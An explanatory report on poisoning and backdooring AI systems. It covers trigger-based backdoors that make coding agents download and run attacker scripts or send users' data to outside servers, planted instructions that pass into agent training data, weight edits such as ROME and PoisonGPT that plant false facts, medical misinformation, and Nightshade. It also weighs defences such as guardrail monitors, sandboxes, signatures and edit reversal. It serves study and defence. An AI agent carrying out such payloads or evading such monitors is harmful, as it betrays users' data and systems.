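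The two ways of counting also show that the payload is unevenly spread over the prompts. If the middle model had a 10.9% chance of producing the payload on every attempt, 97.5% of prompts would produce it at least once, but only 51.9% did. Differences between the three runs explain part of this gap. The rest arises because some wordings set off the backdoor often and others almost never, so an auditor who guessed the trigger could still miss the backdoor by testing only a few prompts.

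In the controls, clean models never produced the payload, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. These controls are good evidence that the poison caused the behaviour, although a clean model was very unlikely to pass the attacker's web address to a terminal without having seen it. They are weaker evidence that the company name alone is the trigger, because the prompts for that trigger were all requests to set something up, and the controls did not include the same requests with another company's name in the path.

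The team searched the models' output for the command but did not run it. A language-model judge classified 98.5% of the commands produced after the company name as functional. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests backdoored models inside working coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It treats producing a payload and completing an attack as separate outcomes, since the model may write a faulty command.

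### Why stated rules and ordinary triggers are harder to deal with

The results above come from documents that read like ordinary technical writing and state as fact a rule that a certain situation calls for a certain command. The team also tried sample conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. These demonstrations did far worse than stated rules. In the largest model, they reached 3.2% with the company name, compared with 92.7% for stated rules, and 0.0% with the rare string, compared with 10.5%.

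Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which post-training can easily overwrite with thousands of other responses, while a stated rule teaches it something closer to a belief about the world. Post-training on terminal use never contradicts that belief, so the model can still draw on it when choosing a command. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the sample conversations also used chat formats different from the finished agent's. The model may have associated the behaviour with those formats.

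Whatever the reason, this makes filtering harder, because stated rules, the more effective kind of poison, have no fixed format to search for. A developer can search web text for passages that resemble chat transcripts, but would mostly catch the less effective kind.

The company name is also harder to defend against than the rare string. An attacker has to get a rare string in front of the agent, for instance on a web page, and the operator can strip odd characters from the input. A path with the company's name appears in the victim's own work, and removing it would break the task. A list of the poisoned paths would not help either, because the backdoor worked about as well on paths that had never appeared in the poison (92.0% after fine-tuning, against 92.2% on paths that had). Testers outside the company may never type such a path, so they may miss the backdoor.

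However, the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may exaggerate the effect of the trigger. The team tested the rare string on unrelated jobs such as listing files and excluded requests to download or install anything. It tested the company name on set-up requests, where downloading and running a script is a natural next step.

### The effect of model size and the amount of poison

The attack success rate rose with model size, whereas in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, larger models kept less of a planted preference after instruction tuning. These results are compatible because the experiments planted and measured different things. Instruction tuning can dilute a general preference, but it rarely involves one company's file paths. Graf and colleagues also measured the preference before and after tuning, so they could calculate how much remained. Hu and colleagues could not do this because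 the backdoor hardly showed before fine-tuning. Their larger models may have remembered the rule better, or they may have been better at turning a remembered rule into a command.

Hu and colleagues expect models at production scale to be at least as vulnerable. Their evidence for that is weak, because they tested only three model sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights, and left out the middle training stage that many developers now add.

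The results for smaller amounts of poison are much noisier. In a single training run of the largest model, the team used the rare string as the trigger and cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of tokens. The agent still produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and never did on the same tasks without the trigger. But a run with 50,000 documents gave only 0.8%, which makes sense only as random variation around a very weak effect. Single attempts succeeded 0.07% of the time in the first run and 0.04% in the second. A single run of the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, while the three main runs at that size averaged 4.0% with ten times as many.

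All five runs with 250 poisoned documents ended at 0.0%, although 250 were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. The comparison is rough because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, but 2,500 of them contain slightly more text than the 250 longer ones used for gibberish and still produced a far weaker backdoor. Planting a command that has to survive post-training seems to take much more poison than making a pretrained model produce gibberish.

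### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues assumed that the developer's post-training data was clean, which is optimistic for agents. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model browse websites or use tools, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned this kind of data so that a trigger made the agent send its user's information to an outside server.

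Here the attacker needed very few poisoned examples. A customer-service agent trained on about 4,000 examples produced the payload in 97.1% of triggered tasks when 100 of the examples were poisoned. With 80 poisoned examples the rate was about 1%, and with 40 it was zero. For a web-browsing agent trained on about 45,000 examples, 454 poisoned examples produced a rate of 99.1%. Triggers made of meaningful text again worked best. When 5% of examples were poisoned, one such trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random string of similar length.

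The attacker doesn't need access to the dataset. In another test, the team planted instructions in web pages and tool results that the teacher would read. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and recordings of its mistakes became training data for the student model. The student followed the same planted instructions in 17% of customer-service tasks before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards. In web tasks, the rate rose from 41% to 91.7%. Text planted on a web page normally affects an agent only while the agent is reading it, but here it changed another model's weights.

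Boisvert and colleagues then tried several ways to find the poisoned examples. They ran four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, over the training data. When the attacker had edited the recordings directly, the most sensitive guardrail caught fewer than 8% of the poisoned examples. It also flagged 9% of clean web examples and 52% of clean customer-service examples, the latter because they are full of addresses and card numbers.

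Screening did better on recordings that still contained the planted instructions. One guardrail caught 69.3% of the poisoned web examples without flagging any clean ones. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, which the team considers enough for an attack because 225 produced some successes in the earlier test. However, 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and they do not report training an agent on the filtered data, so screening may be more useful against this kind of poison than they suggest.

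They also tested a weight-based detector called Watch the Weights. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, finds the main directions of change, and raises an alarm when an input activates the model unusually strongly along those directions. It caught every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and every clean web task, so its alarms provided little or no information. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to calibration data that did not resemble the agent's real work closely enough to define what was normal.

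Further fine-tuning on clean data didn't help much. After thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still 100% for web browsing and above 90% for customer service. Souly and colleagues had seen a backdoor in Llama almost disappear, but they used 100,000 clean examples. Boisvert and colleagues also started with very heavily poisoned models, with a quarter to half of the training examples carrying the payload.

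A user is unlikely to notice any of this from the agent's work. Most of the poisoned web agent's training data was genuine and useful, so it completed 16.3% of its tasks, compared with 0.6% for the model before fine-tuning.

### Poisoned models offered for download

An attacker can also fine-tune a model and publish it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, treats poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to make an agent run an attacker's code.

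Publishing a poisoned model costs little. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reported this in July.

A similar experiment also measured how well the backdoor worked. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight coding models for about $30 to add a harmless marker whenever they repaired code from one particular software project. All five added it in 100% of 613 repairs to that project and in none of 328 repairs elsewhere, and they still fixed the bugs. The trigger was the project itself, so there was no odd string to find. Mada, who works for a company that sells AI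 security, controlled the whole fine-tuning set, and about a third of it was poison, so such a clean result is less surprising than it looks. Still, the experiment shows that users learn little about whether a model has this kind of backdoor by testing it on other code.

Editing a model's weights directly can backdoor it without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons turned a capable model into a backdoored agent. The technique is called Lazarus, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could detect the edits as anomalies in the weights. This counts against the claim in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) that nobody can tell a backdoor from any other ability until the trigger appears. The claim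 may still be true of backdoors learned in training, which can leave smaller changes spread over many weights.

### Provenance

Provenance means knowing where data or model weights came from. A developer can reduce the chance of poisoning by favouring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. But Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison, and their poison looks like ordinary documentation. Developers who collect their own recordings can't assume they are clean either, since the teacher may have read a planted instruction.

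A user can compare a downloaded model's cryptographic hash with the one the original developer published. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that this already solves the problem of malicious fine-tunes, because a modified model has a new hash and anyone who insists on the original is unaffected. The check does detect modified models, but it doesn't help if the original was poisoned in pretraining, because the hash would still match. It also doesn't protect the many users who want a modified model. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes the popular trade in models with weights edited to stop them refusing requests, and demonstrates a backdoored 7-billion-weight model stealing credentials through a coding agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that signatures, hashes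 and other provenance records make a model's history clearer but cannot establish that it behaves safely.

Good records can still help correct a model. If a developer later learns that a source was poisoned, they can use the records to find which documents to delete before retraining. Hu and colleagues' largest model took four and a half days to pretrain on 16 processors, so repeating the pretraining is affordable, but doing so for a commercial model would be extremely expensive.

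### Limits on the agent and checks before it acts

Least privilege, sandboxing and checks on actions can contain the damage even when nobody knows the trigger, but they leave the poisoned weights unchanged.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that fixes a bug does not need the company's cloud passwords. Sandboxing means running the agent's commands in an isolated environment, away from the user's other files and preferably without open access to the internet. A sandbox that allows connections only to approved addresses would stop the payload of Hu and colleagues by blocking the download. It offers less protection against the payload of Boisvert and colleagues if the agent can send email or update customer records, since an attacker could use these channels to send the data out. Neither measure prevents a coding agent from writing subtly insecure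 code into the project it is supposed to edit.

A check before each action can be a list of permitted commands, a request for human approval, or a second model that judges whether the action fits the task. Hu and colleagues recommend such checks as the more practical defence, because a backdoored agent must eventually issue its command whatever the trigger was. They did not test any. Boisvert and colleagues found that two specialised guardrails gave little protection at run time, and that general-purpose models used as judges varied enormously:

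| Judge | Web tasks: harmful actions caught | Web tasks: false positives | Customer service: harmful actions caught | Customer service: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% | 0% | 88% | 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 0% | 23% | 34% |

The customer-service test had only 25 tasks, so those rates are rough, but the contrast with web browsing is too large to be chance. A web agent asked to find a product has no reason to send data to an unknown server, but a customer-service agent handles personal data in nearly every task, and whether it should pass the data on depends on the whole conversation. Oddly, the largest model caught fewer harmful web actions than its smaller versions, which suggests that the results depend heavily on how the judge is instructed.

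Even low false positive rates add up, because agents take many actions. If each task requires 50 actions and a check wrongly stops 1% of actions, it interrupts about 40% of tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A person who has to approve that many harmless commands will probably stop reading them carefully. Requiring approval only for a few risky kinds of action, such as running downloaded code or contacting a new address, is more practical.

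A developer who catches the command once can also use it to repair the model. The payload of Hu and colleagues always uses the same web address, which also appears in their poisoned documents, so the developer can search the training data for that address, delete those documents and retrain. Fine-tuning against the payload would take less compute. That worked quickly on the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, which make a model switch to German, but nobody has yet tried it on this one. Someone who only downloaded the model has no training data to search, but can still fine-tune against the command or switch to another model.

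## False facts planted in medical text and in edited weights

An attacker can plant a false fact in a model through the training data or by editing the weights directly. The false fact needs no trigger and reads like any other sentence, so it is harder to recognise than the command a backdoored coding agent eventually issues, which a defender can block.

### Vaccine misinformation in a training set

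In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues simulated a training-data attack on the Pile, a popular open dataset that includes medical papers. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they used AI to generate 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. The lowest share of poison that did harm was 0.001% of training tokens, or one million out of 100 billion. This took 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The increase is small, and the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it occurred on adversarial prompts, so the effect on everyday questions may differ.

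The poison contained a little over twice as many tokens as the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. But false claims about vaccines, like Pravda's claims about Ukraine, compete with a lot of other text, so an attacker might need more articles for a larger dataset. If the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data, poisoning 0.001% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about 119,000 articles of the same length. The team generated more than that in a day, although web filters would discard many of them.

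Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. As with backdoors, the damage barely affects a benchmark score if few of the questions concern the poisoned subject. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* that many medical benchmarks use exam-style questions, which mainly test recall. They recommend newer benchmarks that make a model reason through realistic cases, where they think manipulated logic is more likely to show.

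That expectation may be too optimistic, because a model can reason well from a false premise. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that treated a false fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this for each of 24 false facts. In one case they trained the model to treat 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the temperature for baking cakes, then gave it related tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally applied the false facts in such tasks. Most of the facts also persisted when the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

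Implausible facts were less stable. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal states with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. The most implausible facts looked different from genuine knowledge inside the model, but more plausible ones often looked much the same. Probes may therefore help auditors least with the claims most likely to deceive patients. However, Slocum and colleagues trained their models on far more concentrated misinformation than Alber and colleagues did, and nobody knows whether a poison rate of 0.001% plants a fact as firmly.

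### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Repairing the poisoned medical models proved difficult. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that neither adjustments after training nor letting the model retrieve documents solved the problem. Alber and colleagues instead checked the output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the relations between them. Each entry is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (insulin, treats, hyperglycaemia). A check of this kind works roughly as follows:

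1. A program picks out the medical claims in an answer.
2. It converts each claim into a triple, replacing synonyms with the graph's standard terms.
3. It looks for that triple in the graph.
4. It accepts the claim if the triple is there and flags it if not.

Suppose a model writes that nitroprusside is a treatment for high blood sugar. The program replaces "high blood sugar" with "hyperglycaemia" and forms the triple (nitroprusside, treats, hyperglycaemia). The graph links nitroprusside to high blood pressure, which the drug does treat, and links hyperglycaemia to insulin. It has no treatment link between nitroprusside and hyperglycaemia, so the program flags the claim. A reviewer can see which link is missing. The check doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, so a hospital could use it with a model whose weights it cannot inspect.

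In a simulation, the team's check had a recall of 91.9%, meaning that it flagged 91.9% of the harmful content, and an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These two figures imply a precision of about 80.3% (the review gives 81.3%, which does not quite fit its other figures), so roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. That share would be higher in real use if harmful passages are rarer there. If half of the simulation's passages were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, among 1,000 passages of which only 10 are harmful, it would flag 9 correctly and about 223 wrongly.

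Simple triples also leave out much of what makes medical advice safe. Aspirin relieves fever, so a graph may accept that claim even when the patient is a child with flu, for whom aspirin carries a risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition. A graph without dosage limits cannot catch an answer that doubles the maximum dose of paracetamol. An answer that leaves out a vital warning may contain no false triples. A correct claim about a new treatment will also raise a false alarm until somebody updates the graph.

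Attackers can also target the graph itself. Developers often build these graphs from published papers, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could corrupt them with text from a language model. Expert review would make a graph safer but would delay the addition of new findings.

### How rank-one editing changes a fact

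An attacker who has a model's weights can plant a false fact by editing them, without any poisoned documents. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to study how language models store facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). They first had to find where the model retrieves a fact. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

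They located facts with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and they record its internal states. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model's answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded states. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state matters for recalling the fact.

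Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise reduced the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers look up facts about a subject.

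ROME treats one matrix in such a layer as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the subject, and the value is a vector that carries information about it. To change a fact, ROME changes the matrix so that the same key produces a different value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

- W is the original matrix and W′ the edited one.
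- k is the subject's key, which the researchers average over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
- v is the new value, which they find by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer.
- Wk is the old value, so v − Wk is the change they want.
- C summarises how keys normally vary, as estimated from Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, helps to limit the effect on other facts.
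- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, the new value. For example, take a matrix that turns the key (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the key (0, 1) into (0, 3), with no other keys, so that C has no effect. To make the first key produce (5, 1), ROME adds (3, 1) to the matrix's first column. The second key still produces (0, 3). In a real model the keys overlap, so an edit can slightly disturb other facts.

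The edit is called rank-one because it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

### PoisonGPT and edited medical models

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it would answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models, under an account name that differed from EleutherAI's by one missing letter. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin disclosed what they had done.

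The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin present this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, but the evidence is weak, since nobody would expect a false answer about the Moon landing to affect a test of toxic language. The upload is more instructive, because the attackers did not have to break into EleutherAI's account. They could rely on users to overlook a misspelling of its name.

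In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues tested rank-one edits more thoroughly, on 1,025 biomedical facts in four models of 6 to 8 billion weights. Each edit altered about 1.1% of a model's weights. The edits made the false answers much more likely, even when the researchers reworded the question, but did not change perplexity on ordinary text. The researchers also edited Llama 3 8B with 1,048 false statements based on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model gave a different answer from the original in 36.0% of cases.

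Han and colleagues conclude that an edited model absorbs the false fact into its wider knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found nearly the opposite with AlphaEdit, a newer editing method. Their edits often established one part or consequence of a false fact but did not carry over reliably to related tasks. The two teams used different models and different tests. Han and colleagues checked whether generated text resembled the planted statement, while Slocum and colleagues used a harder test, checking whether the model applied the fact when a task required it. Edited facts therefore seem shallower than facts learned from many documents. An auditor who suspects a particular claim could ask the model about its consequences and look for contradictions.

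### Finding and reversing an edit

Earlier detectors needed a list of suspect facts to check. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used only the weights. They put an edited matrix into a model, gave the model a fixed, meaningless input and trained other weights in the same layer until the model produced the planted answer. After training on 600 known edits, the method identified the planted answer behind new ROME edits 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Applied to PoisonGPT, it might produce "Yuri Gagarin" but not the question that triggers that answer. Knowing the answer would still narrow the search considerably.

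Youssef and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size, to reverse edits. A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong to override the original fact, so much of it tends to end up in the largest pieces. The researchers removed these pieces and kept the rest, which required neither the original matrix nor any information about the planted fact. The table gives the best results for 310 edits per model.

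| Model | Largest pieces removed | Original answer restored | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method removes false answers more reliably than it restores true ones, and it works less well on the newer models. The results also somewhat overstate how well it would work for a defender without the original model, because the researchers used the original's answers to choose the best number of pieces to remove from each model. That choice matters, since removing one piece restored 87.1% of answers in GPT2-XL but only 5.5% in Llama 3. The repair did little further damage to Llama 3, which scored about as well on six language tests after the reversal as before it.

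The same operation can help detect edits to a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations the model gave for the same passage. GPT-J averaged 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones, while Llama 3 averaged 1.84 and 1.36. These are averages, so a scanner would still need a threshold that separates individual models without too many false positives.

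Removing whole pieces also erases any useful edits, such as corrections to outdated facts. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse only the harmful edits. Their method shrinks selected entries within the largest pieces, so that the model's output on the facts chosen for reversal comes close to what it would be without those pieces. They made 100 edits to each model and reversed 50.

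Completely removing the largest pieces from Llama 3 with ROME edits restored the original output for 79% of the chosen facts but preserved only 31% of the other edits. The selective method restored 76% and preserved 84%. With MEMIT, an editing method that changes several layers, the selective method restored only 59% and preserved 55%. Editing the chosen facts back also restored 59% in that test but preserved 77%, although the selective method often preserved more on a second dataset. Jiang and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the harmful edits, which may be the hardest part in practice.

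Reversal is mainly useful when the original model is missing or the edited model contains later work that the owner wants to keep. It would probably not help with Alber and colleagues' models, because ordinary training changes many matrices at once and is unlikely to leave the false fact in a few large pieces.

### What a model signature proves

A user can avoid many edited models by checking where a model came from. Unlike the hash comparison described earlier, a digital signature also ties the hashes to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released its first full set of signing tools in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the format that followed in June.

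The developer's software calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer should have. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anything has changed since the signing. NVIDIA signs its models this way.

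A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these files. The table shows what this means for the attacks above.

| What happened | Does checking the signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights after the developer signed them | Yes |
| An attacker edited a copy and signed it under a lookalike name | Only if the user checks the signer's name against the real developer's |
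| Someone edited the weights before the developer signed them | No |
| The developer trained the model on poisoned text | No |

Google (2025) recommends verifying a model's signature whenever someone uploads the model to a hub, selects it for an application or uses it as the starting point for further training. Google adds that the training infrastructure itself must be trustworthy, though securing it does not keep false articles out of the training data.

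Connecting a model to its training data is much harder than signing its files. Huynh and Hardouin point out that publishing the data and code does not prove that they produced the model, because small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce the exact weights. Their company was developing a tool to prove cryptographically which data and code had produced a model, so they had a commercial interest in the problem, but their technical point is sound.

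A more modest approach is to sign a record of how the developer made the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) proposes such tamper-proof records, and Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training-data sources to their format. The record would still be the developer's own account, but nobody could alter it later without detection. It would also let users such as hospitals check whether a model had trained on a website later found to be poisoned.

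## Image generators: Nightshade and hidden triggers

Image generators can also learn false associations, and some artists now cause this on purpose. In a diffusion model, a text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector, and the denoising network uses these vectors at every step, in its cross-attention layers. These layers compare each region of the unfinished picture with every token and draw most information from the tokens that match best. For the prompt "a dog on a beach", the regions that become the dog draw mainly on "dog". Most current models work on a compressed version of the picture, a grid of numerical features that an image encoder calculates, rather than directly on pixels. If a training picture's features don't match its appearance, the network can learn the wrong link between word and image.

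### How Nightshade corrupts a concept

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, exploited this gap between features and appearance. Suppose someone wants a model to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The Nightshade program takes a correctly captioned photograph of a dog, x, and a generated picture of a cat, xₐ. It then looks for a small change to the pixels, δ, that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(xₐ)‖²

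while keeping the visible difference below a limit. F is the image encoder, so the formula measures how far the altered photograph's features are from the cat's. A person still sees a dog with a suitable caption, but the model trains on something close to a cat with the label "dog".

The Nightshade paper tested its attack on three then-current models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd, by updating each with 100,000 new captioned pictures. It also tested a smaller model trained from scratch on a million. With about 50 poisoned pictures, 70–80% of the generated images for the target concept were wrong, and with 200, more than 84% were. A cruder attack that put dog captions on cat pictures needed about 750 to reach 85%.

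So few poisoned pictures are enough because most concepts are rare in the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns appear in less than 0.04% of captions. At that rate, an update of 100,000 pictures would include at most 40 clean pictures for each of these nouns, so 100 poisoned pictures would outnumber them.

The figure of 100 pictures therefore depends on the size of the update. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch with more clean pictures of a concept, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion, at about 2% of the clean ones. The large models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept. If the 2% held at that scale, poisoning one concept in a model trained from scratch would take nearly 20,000 pictures. Souly and colleagues found no such growth for text backdoors,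 but their trigger was rare, whereas a concept such as "dog" has many clean examples.

The damage also spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". The table shows the share of wrong pictures from SDXL. The first column gives the distance between two concepts in the text encoder.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong with 100 poisoned pictures | Wrong with 300 |
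|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Clean models also got up to 8% of pictures wrong by this measure, so the last row shows no effect. Poisoning many concepts at once did worsen pictures for unrelated prompts. With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6. Pure noise scores 49.4. But this took 25,000 poisoned pictures alongside 100,000 clean ones, a far higher share than artists are likely to achieve in a dataset of hundreds of millions.

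Further training on clean pictures removed the poison only slowly. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still got the targeted concept wrong 84% of the time after training on 200,000 clean ones. Shan and colleagues argue that developers have few remedies other than returning to an older version of the model.

### Protection or sabotage

Shan and colleagues think this persistence makes Nightshade useful. A website can ask crawlers not to collect its pictures, but a developer can ignore the request, and the artist cannot reliably find out. Poisoned pictures give developers a reason to comply. Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze together had passed 8.8 million downloads, according to Research in Germany's *Light in the darkness* (2025). Glaze hinders people who fine-tune a model on 10 to 20 pictures by one artist to copy that artist's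 style, whereas Nightshade changes the base model for everyone. Interest in both grew again in March 2025, when ChatGPT users produced many pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli. Copyright protects particular works but not a style, so the law offers artists little help against such imitation.

Opponents consider the poisoning sabotage, and the experiments give them some support. It harms people who scraped nothing, such as a student who builds on a public model or a user who asks for a husky and gets a cat. Even a developer who respects every opt-out may collect a poisoned picture that someone reposted on another site. However, Shan and colleagues demonstrated the damage only on models they had trained or updated themselves, and a developer who licenses its pictures faces little risk.

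The idea has since spread beyond art. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to feed AI crawlers computer code with subtle errors. Its organisers want to damage language models in general, so the argument that Nightshade protects a particular artist's work doesn't apply here. Users of the generated code are the most likely to suffer from its errors. As with Nightshade, developers can also collect the public poison and use it to build a filter.

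### How LightShed finds and removes the poison

Ordinary data filters do badly against Nightshade. When Shan and colleagues removed pictures with unusually high training error, they caught 47% of the poison but also wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. A filter that checks whether caption and picture match caught 89% of crude, mislabelled poison but only 47% of Nightshade's, also with 10% false positives. Writing new captions for every picture reduced the attack success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning model usually recognised the dog and wrote "dog" again.

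Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, instead looked for the pattern that the program leaves in the pixels. Anyone can run Nightshade, so they could produce as many poisoned examples as they needed. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed works:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds something from it, to ignore what a picture shows and output only the added pattern.
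2. Measure the entropy of that output, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i.
3. Flag the picture if the entropy is above a threshold.
4. Subtract the pattern from the picture to clean it.

If the autoencoder finds nothing, its output is blank and the entropy is 0. If half of the pixels are 0, a quarter are +1 and a quarter are −1, the entropy is 1.5. The method works because the added patterns are much more regular than the pictures they alter.

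LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no clean ones. A false positive rate too small to show up in a test could still mean thousands of wrongly flagged pictures in a dataset of a billion, but a developer can easily spare them. A more serious limitation is that the detector was trained on examples from existing tools. Foerster and colleagues found that one detector could recognise several of these tools, but a tool that adds less regular patterns might escape it. Other cleaning methods don't need such examples. For instance, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) uses general-purpose image models to remove protective patterns.

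Shan and colleagues had already argued that even if developers learned to detect Nightshade, the poison would then mark pictures as "do not train", which is what the artists wanted. That holds if the developer throws the flagged pictures away. But LightShed can also clean them, and a developer willing to ignore an opt-out will probably be willing to do that too. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Foerster called for more resilient protection designed around artists. For now, Nightshade seems to work mainly against developers who don't check their data.

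### BlackMirror: comparing the picture with the prompt

Nightshade needs no trigger because it corrupts the images a model generates for an everyday word. An attacker who wants the fault to stay hidden until a trigger appears can plant a backdoor. When triggered, the model may produce a fixed image, add a small patch such as a logo, change the style, or replace one object with another. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning captioned pictures, retraining the text encoder, or editing the cross-attention weights.

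*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs only prompts and the resulting pictures. An earlier detector of this kind, UFID, varies the prompt slightly and raises an alarm if the pictures remain too similar. This works when an attack makes the model produce a fixed image, but UFID can miss an attack that only swaps dogs for cats, because the model still generates a different scene each time. BlackMirror therefore checks individual objects.

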